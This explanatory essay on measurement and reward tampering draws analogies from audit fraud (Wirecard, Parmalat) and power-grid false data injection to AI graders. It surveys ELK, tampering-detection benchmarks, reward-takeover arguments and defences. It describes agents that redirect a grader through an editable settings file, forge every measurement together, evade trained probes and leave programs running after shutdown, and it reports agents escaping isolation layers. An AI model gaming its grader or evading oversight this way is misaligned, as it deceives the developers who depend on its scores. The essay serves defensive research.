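Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion that was supposedly in trustee accounts. The company then conceded that the money probably did not exist.

When a trustee holds a company's money in a bank account, the bank's customer is the trustee rather than the company. An auditor who asks only the trustee to confirm the balance gets no evidence from the bank. If the company chose the trustee, it also chose the auditor's only source. To get independent evidence, the auditor has to ask the bank directly, using contact details that came from neither the company nor the trustee.

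The criminal trial in Munich concerns the business that supposedly earned the money. According to the indictment, former chief executive Markus Braun and others recorded billions in invented revenue, mostly through three partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines that were supposed to process card payments for Wirecard. Braun denies the charges and says the business was real and others diverted its profits without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge called that theory speculation and said the court had found no indication that the partner business existed, Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported.

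A direct confirmation would have shown that the money was not in the account, whether the company had invented it or someone had stolen it.

The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings since December 2022, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). In early December 2026, prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted for Braun and his two co-defendants.

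Investors have also sued EY. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 that they could not pursue these claims through a model case, a procedure that settles common questions for many investors at once. This was because claims against an auditor fall outside the old version of the law on model cases, according to Schebitz's *Wirecard* (2026). The ruling upheld a Munich decision from February 2025 that Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) describes as a blow to the hopes of thousands of shareholders. But some investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they can now ask courts to resume individual lawsuits that had been on hold, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether EY's audits were negligent.

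### What the US standard requires

The PCAOB adopted the current version of AS 2310 in September 2023. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023), the board replaced the earlier version partly because its inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations and because some auditors had failed to keep control of the process. The earlier version already required auditors to keep that control.

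Under the new standard, the auditor has to choose the items to confirm, send each request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, including the company, the auditor must ask the outside party to send it again, directly to the auditor. If no direct reply follows, the auditor has to treat the request as unanswered and look for other evidence. The same applies if the only reply is spoken.

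The standard lists three signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a confirmation:

- The reply comes from a different address from the one on the request.
- It has no signature and nothing else to identify the sender.
- Nothing in it shows that the sender is answering the auditor's request.

Wasendorf's forgeries would probably have passed all three tests. His replies came from the address on the request because that address was his, and he forged the signature on the auditor's own form. The separate requirement that the auditor make sure the request is properly addressed would have helped. Checks on the reply can reveal a mismatch with the request, but they can't detect that the request itself had the wrong address.

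Before using an intermediary, such as an electronic confirmation service, an auditor must understand how the service prevents interception and alteration, and determine whether those controls work. The auditor must also consider whether the audited company could override the controls, for instance because it owns part of the service or has a contract that gives it special rights. If it could, the auditor may not use the service. This rule is a good model for a grader that receives readings through a message queue or proxy. Before relying on such a component, the developer should check whether anything the agent controls can change its settings.

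For cash held by others, the auditor must either get a confirmation or look directly at the outside party's records, for example on a bank's secure website. Like a confirmation letter, direct access can be faked if the company supplies the address. The link may lead to a copy of the bank's website that the company built.

### Why the route matters more than the number of sources

The likelihood ratios that the Lausanne examiners used for bottle caps also show what a confirmation is worth. Suppose a bank always confirms money that exists, and let $q$ be the probability that a confirming reply arrives when the money is missing. Then

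$$\text{likelihood ratio in favour of the money existing} = \frac{1}{q}.$$

If the company controls the address and is willing to forge a reply, $q$ and the ratio are both 1, so the reply should not change the auditor's belief. Further confirmations through the same address also have a ratio of 1, however honest the banks are, because none of the requests reaches a bank.

Suppose the money is missing at one company in 100. If the auditor receives a confirmation through an address the company controls, the chance that the money is missing is still 1 in 100, because a dishonest company can forge the reply. If the auditor contacts the bank directly and only 5% of dishonest companies can still arrange a false reply, a confirmation lowers the chance to about 1 in 2,000.

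In the import example, the software equivalent of P.O. Box 706 is a false network address. The grader may read the receiving service's address from a settings file in the project folder. An agent that can edit this file can direct the grader to its own program, which always reports 10,000 records. The real service's log still shows 9,700, but the grader no longer reads it. Signed replies would expose the switch only if the agent didn't also supply the key for checking them. Addresses and keys therefore belong in the grading environment, like the database configuration.

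### Whether collusion defeats a direct channel

A direct channel can't prevent a bank employee from lying. If the company has bribed the employee who answers, the auditor will receive a false balance from the right address with a genuine signature. Companies that can no longer divert the mail also have more reason to look for such an accomplice. If half of dishonest companies had one, the chance in the example above would fall only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

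Confirming more accounts does little to expose this kind of fraud. A company chooses where it banks, so it can report all its invented money at the one bank where it has an accomplice and keep accurate accounts everywhere else. Parmalat's €3.95 billion was supposedly in a single account, as was the false balance at Peregrine.

Changing who answers is more useful. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether a respondent has a motive to mislead them, and suggests addressing the request to a specific person in the organisation as one response to a risk of fraud. An auditor could, for instance, write to the bank's head office instead of the branch that handles the account. Checking the bank's records directly may also help, since an employee who can sign a letter can't necessarily alter the ledger.

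Collusion is also harder and riskier than renting a post office box, because the company has to find someone willing, keep paying them and trust them not to talk. One of the three defendants in the Wirecard trial, Oliver Bellenhaus, has confirmed the main points of the indictment and become the prosecution's chief witness.

An accomplice who confirms a false balance can't make the money available to spend. Parmalat could not pay its creditors from its account, whatever the confirmation letter said. An auditor who suspects collusion could therefore ask the company to move much of the balance to an account at another bank that the auditor chooses, then confirm that it arrived. The company might borrow the money for a day, so the auditor would also need to check for new loans. Faking the balance would then require a lender as well as an accomplice.

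## When every measurement is corrupted together

A company with an accomplice at the bank and a lender who kept the loan secret could pass every audit check described so far. The bank would confirm the balance, the test transfer would arrive, and the auditor would receive the same evidence an honest company would have supplied. In the import example, an agent could lose 300 records and forge the tests, the database measurement and the log so that all three show success.

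Let $m$ be all the readings together and let $g$ be any rule that turns them into a score. If a successful import and a forged one produce the same $m$, they get the same score $g(m)$, whether $g$ is a majority vote, a trained classifier or a very capable language model.

Readings that vary by chance have a similar limit. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of readings. A detector that flags a share $d$ of forged episodes and a share $f$ of honest ones then satisfies

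$$d - f \le \delta.$$

If $\delta = 0$, a detector that flags 5% of forged episodes must also flag 5% of honest ones, so it does no better than flagging episodes at random. The theorem about corrupted reward channels and the proof about errors shared by all judges use the same reasoning.

Replaying old readings is one way to reach $\delta = 0$. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, recorded normal readings and played them back to the plant's control systems during its attack.

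### False readings that fit together

Replay works only if the old readings are still plausible. An attacker who needs particular false values can calculate them instead, as Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, demonstrated. A grid's control centre estimates $n$ unknown quantities $x$, such as voltage angles, from $m$ meter readings $z$:

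$$z = Hx + e.$$

The layout and lines of the grid determine the matrix $H$, and $e$ contains the meters' errors. The control centre finds the estimate $\hat x$ that best fits the readings, then computes the size of the residual, $\lVert z - H\hat x\rVert$. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some readings are bad.

An attacker can pick any error $c$ and add $a = Hc$ to the readings. Those additions are exactly what the meters would have shown if the true state had moved by $c$, so the best fit moves to $\hat x + c$. The amount left over doesn't change:

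$$\lVert (z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c)\rVert = \lVert z - H\hat x\rVert.$$

Suppose three meters measure one quantity, so $H$ is a column of three ones and the best fit is the average. An attacker raises one reading by 5, then two, then all three:

| Readings | Best fit | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 101, 99 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 105, 101, 99 | 101.7 | 4.3 |
| 105, 106, 99 | 103.3 | 5.4 |
| 105, 106, 104 | 105 | 1.4 |

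If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of about 2.4 gives false alarms 5% of the time. This threshold catches an attacker who changes one or two meters but misses one who changes all three.

An attacker doesn't always need to control every meter. Each meter the attacker doesn't control imposes one condition on $c$, that the meter's reading must not change. Since $c$ contains $n$ numbers, some non-zero $c$ can always satisfy $n-1$ such conditions, so controlling $m-n+1$ meters is always enough. That is 3 meters in the example above, and 824 in a simulated grid with 300 junctions, 1,122 meters and 299 unknown quantities.

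An attacker can often succeed with far fewer meters. Liu and colleagues found that four well-chosen meters were enough in that grid, because most meters don't respond to a change in any one place. An ordinary PC found a suitable attack in about a tenth of a second. The 1,122 meters therefore gave less protection than five counters of the same records would, since an attacker would have to corrupt all five counters but only four meters. Shifting one chosen quantity by a chosen amount was harder, but in most cases it still took only 10 meters.

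The attacker has to know $H$ and be able to change the readings before the control centre uses them. Power companies keep their configurations secret, though Liu and colleagues point out that commercial maps and satellite photos reveal a good deal about them. The simulations also used a simplified linear model of a grid. For a training signal, the equivalent of knowing $H$ is knowing what each sensor should show after a successful episode. An agent that has read the grader's code may already know this.

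Bobba and colleagues (2010) proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks. A basic set contains just enough meters to determine the state. If the attacker can't alter them, the only $c$ that leaves their readings unchanged is zero. If the protected meters leave some quantity undetermined, the attacker can shift its estimate and alter the other meters' readings to match.

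Protecting one of the three meters is therefore enough in the small example. If the first reading stays at 100 and the attacker raises the other two, the amount left over is 4.3, which sets off the alarm. The large grid needs 299 protected meters, about a quarter of the total.

### The diamond in the vault

A grid's control centre has a formula for how its meters should behave. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a harder case, in which an AI system's actions are too complicated for people to follow. The system operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. It has a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches for a sequence whose forecast footage looks good to a person, then carries it out.

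People can check a simple sequence of actions, such as closing a door. A complicated one might swap the diamond for a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the footage would look just as good. A search that selects sequences by how good the footage looks can find one of these even if it wasn't designed to deceive.

Christiano and colleagues think it is worth installing more cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on this. It may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Sending a person to look has the same problem, because an inspector is another sensor. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

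Paul Christiano has described how adding sensors could end badly for a whole economy. In his story, AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people judge them by results. A factory colludes with its auditors, so people audit the auditors. A drone system fakes messages from a captured city, so people add satellites. Each fix works, but AI systems gradually take over building the sensors and the networks that connect them, until people no longer understand either well enough to think of new checks. Eventually the AI systems corrupt all the sensors together, and no report shows that anything is wrong. Christiano says the story is more pessimistic than what he actually expects.

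Christiano and colleagues look for a solution in the predictor's internal calculations. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, those calculations must somehow account for the tampering. A second component, the reporter, could learn to answer questions using those calculations. This avoids the limit on measurements because the reporter can use more than the footage.

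People can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. One possible reporter translates what the predictor has inferred about the vault, and another gives the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers in every case that people understand, so training can't distinguish them. They differ when tampering fools people, which is when the developer needs the right one. The report proposes several ways to favour the translating reporter and describes how each could fail.

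### Two signs of faked agreement

Roger and colleagues argue that detecting tampering may be easier than getting a model to reveal everything it has worked out, because tampering may leave two signs. They call the argument speculative.

The first is that failed attempts leave traces. A slightly less skilful version of an agent that forges all three import measurements would sometimes forge only two, and the log would contradict them. When an agent does honest work badly, it usually fails and all the measurements show the failure. So a developer could ask of any successful episode whether a clumsier version of the same actions would have produced conflicting readings.

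Roger and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this test. Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. The test could also flag an agent for protecting the sensors from someone else's tampering, because a slightly worse defense would again have produced conflicting readings.

The second sign is that faked agreement has a different cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains this with the diamond. Several cameras normally show matching views because light reflects off one stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the views still match, but only because the thief studied the original and made a lookalike. This is true even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy.

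The Alignment Research Center proposed finding an explanation for why the predictor's forecasts agree in cases known to be free of tampering, then checking whether the same explanation holds in each new case. The explanation would have to describe how the predictor's internal calculations produce the matching forecasts. The center did not have an adequate definition of "explanation" when it proposed this, and it expected that finding explanations for a large model would be hard even with one.

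In the import task, all three measurements normally pass because the repaired code delivered the records. If the calculations behind a forecast of three passes don't depend on whether the records arrived, the measurements agree for some other reason.

### What the 2023 benchmarks found

Roger and colleagues built four data sets to test whether detectors could use such signs. Their models are now old and small, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each data set has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, in which all the measurements can be positive even when the outcome is false. The detectors could learn from the measurements in both parts, but not from the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

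The score was the probability that a detector rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Data set | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs about a diamond in a vault | The vault's contents by shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank and in the transactions | Three methods beat the simple ones, but the best was far from perfect |
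| Texts edited according to a list of rules | Whether the edited text contains positive emotion, predictions or a film reference | Two methods beat the simple ones but fell well short of a detector trained on true outcomes |
| Short programs with tests | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No method beat the simple ones |

The stories resemble the audit frauds. In one, the AI system forges the bank's website and invents transaction records. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. In the edited texts, the outcome is whether the original text met a condition. Meeting it triggers three edits, but other rules can trigger similar edits and make the measurements positive even when the original text did not meet the condition.

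The paper contradicts itself about the vault programs. According to one passage, no method came close to a detector trained on the true outcomes, but according to two others, the best methods almost matched it.

The most successful approach overall used the first sign. Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a small classifier on its internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed. They applied it to cases where all the measurements were positive, on the theory that complete tampering would look like failed tampering inside the model. A method based on the second sign worked on the vault programs but did no better than the simple methods on the stories. Some of those simple methods rated fake positives above real ones more than half the time.

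Detection was weakest on the data sets where the model predicted the measurements worst. Its scores for predicting individual measurements, where guessing scores 0.5, were 0.97 for the vault programs, 0.92 for the stories, 0.84 for the edited texts and 0.77 for the programs with tests. A model that can't predict the measurements has probably not worked out what happened, which may explain the weaker detection. But the last two data sets also lack the first sign, and four data sets are too few to tell which problem mattered more.

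The programs with tests don't really involve tampering. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first instead, and it passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody has altered anything, so by the definition used for the import example this is a gap in measurement. Ordinary mistakes also make some tests pass and others fail, so disagreement between tests is of little use to a detector.

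None of the four data sets involved an agent trained to evade detection, a limitation that Roger and colleagues point out. A reader of their post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* has since published a trained predictor for the vault programs so that others can try new methods. Wong and colleagues came closer to testing evasion with experiments in which a model trained against a probe learned to evade it. Their probe looked for cheating in general rather than for either of the two signs, but a model would be under the same pressure to evade a detector for those signs if the detector's output affected the reward.

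Training the agent could also leave such a detector with few examples to learn from. If the grader penalises disagreement between measurements, the agent learns to avoid it, and failed tampering attempts soon become rare. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the agent with weaker penalties for disagreement in an environment where tampering does little harm. For the import task, the developer could have the copy attack an old database and train the detector on the resulting episodes.

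### Will capable agents take control of their reward?

If complete corruption is rare, a developer can live without a reliable detector for it. The argument that it will be rare starts from the effort of coordination. With the earlier invented chances of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/40, an agent forges all three measurements in only one episode out of 800. All three attempts fail with probability

$$\frac12 \times \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{39}{40} \approx 0.44.$$

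In the remaining 56% of episodes, the agent forges some measurements but not all, and the readings disagree. The developer should therefore see about 450 disagreements before the agent first forges every measurement. Honest work with a 5% success rate would earn about 40 full scores in the same 800 episodes, so training would probably favour honest work long before the agent learned to forge everything.

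When sensors share an administrator account, this warning disappears. An attempt to take over the account corrupts either all the measurements or none of them, so the readings never disagree. The argument from effort therefore assumes that sensors have separate weaknesses, that agents corrupt some sensors before they corrupt all of them, and that someone responds to the early signs.

Despite his story, Christiano expects something like this argument to hold for a long time before it eventually fails. He thinks most plausible routes to corrupting sensors pass through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI system could recognise and a grader could then score low.

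*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent will take control of its reward. The paper analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose the import agent has received a score of 1 whenever the records arrived. It may be getting reward for delivering records, or it may be getting reward whenever the score file contains a 1. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, and the paper argues that no observation can refute the second.

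An agent that plans ahead may then have a reason to test the second explanation. Suppose it gives that explanation a probability of 0.2, and an attempt to change the score file would succeed half the time. An attempt is worth $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ on average, compared with 0.05 for an honest repair. If the attempt works, the reward that follows is evidence for the second explanation.

*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, from the University of Oxford, reports a much stronger conclusion from the same work. Under two assumptions, an advanced enough agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. The agent would have to put all available resources into keeping its reward secure, which goes well beyond forging a checksum.

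The argument applies only to an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it. Training may not produce such an agent. It could strengthen useful code-repair habits without giving the agent any goal that involves the score, and the agent might then never look for the score file. The argument also assumes that tampering is possible without unacceptable downsides, and that the agent is capable enough to overcome whoever defends the sensors. With a weaker agent or a well-defended score file, the 0.5 in the calculation falls and honest work becomes the better choice.

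Designers can also try to change the agent's incentives. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and colleagues propose that a capable agent judge future plans by its current reward function. This removes the incentive to corrupt the grader, because the current grader would not rate the result highly, but the agent can still have a reason to corrupt the grader's inputs. Christiano and colleagues note that the vault system already judges every plan by people's current opinion of the forecast footage, and it still has a reason to tamper with the camera.

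The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different agents. The first applies to an agent with modest abilities facing sensors that have separate weaknesses. The second applies to agents that can find and use any route that exists. Such an agent might plan the whole attack before starting, and so produce none of the 450 visible failures. OpenAI's agents had already got past several layers of isolation by July 2026, so a developer shouldn't assume that the difficult route will stay difficult for the next model.

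### One measurement beyond reach

Both positions are compatible with a measurement that the agent can influence only by doing the work. If that measurement responds to the outcome, a successful import and a forged one produce different readings, and the limit at the start of this section doesn't apply.

Suppose a person compares 100 random customer records in the live system with a sealed copy of the old records. If the import damaged 300 of the 10,000 records, the check finds at least one with probability $1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$, even if the agent has forged every other measurement. A protected line count would miss the damage if all 10,000 records arrived but 300 had garbled names. As in the power grid, the defense depends on whether the protected measurements can determine the state.

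The check also has to affect the reward. If the developer runs it on one episode in ten and scores a failure as 0, an agent that corrupts every measurement still earns about 0.9 on average, far more than it would from honest work. The developer could check every episode, or use the errors found in a sample to correct the other updates, as Moya and colleagues did. It could also stop training at the first mismatch and find out how the agent corrupted the measurements. One confirmed mismatch behind three passing measurements justifies stopping, because it shows that their agreement is no longer evidence that they are correct.

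A simpler idea is to leave one kind of data out of training and use it only for checking. According to *Some hacky ELK ideas*, this works best when faking the held-out data takes entirely separate work from faking the rest. A scale under the diamond is therefore a better check than a second camera facing it. One convincing fake could fool both cameras, but it would also need the right weight to fool the scale. An agent that learns about the scale can still plan for it, even if the scale's readings are held out of training.

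A measurement is beyond the agent's reach only if the agent can't corrupt it at any point between the thing measured and the reported score. For the check of sampled customers to qualify, the agent must be unable to predict which customers the person will choose, show the person a false version of the live system, or edit the person's findings. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe would also gain more from attacking this check than anything else, since only this check keeps it from a full score.

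Waiting before measuring can help, because an agent can't easily adapt to questions asked after it loses access. The developer might check the customers a few days after shutting down the agent's container. The agent could still have left a program behind, so the check should run on clean machines. Roger and colleagues think that measurements used for training will usually have to arrive within about a week, which rules out outcomes that take months to appear.

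Some damage also happens before any measurement can reveal it. A developer can restore a database from a backup but can't undo some other actions. For those, Roger and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the measurements and checking its predictions for tampering before the agent acts. That works only if the predictor is reliable on the rare actions that would do the most harm and doesn't collude with the agent.
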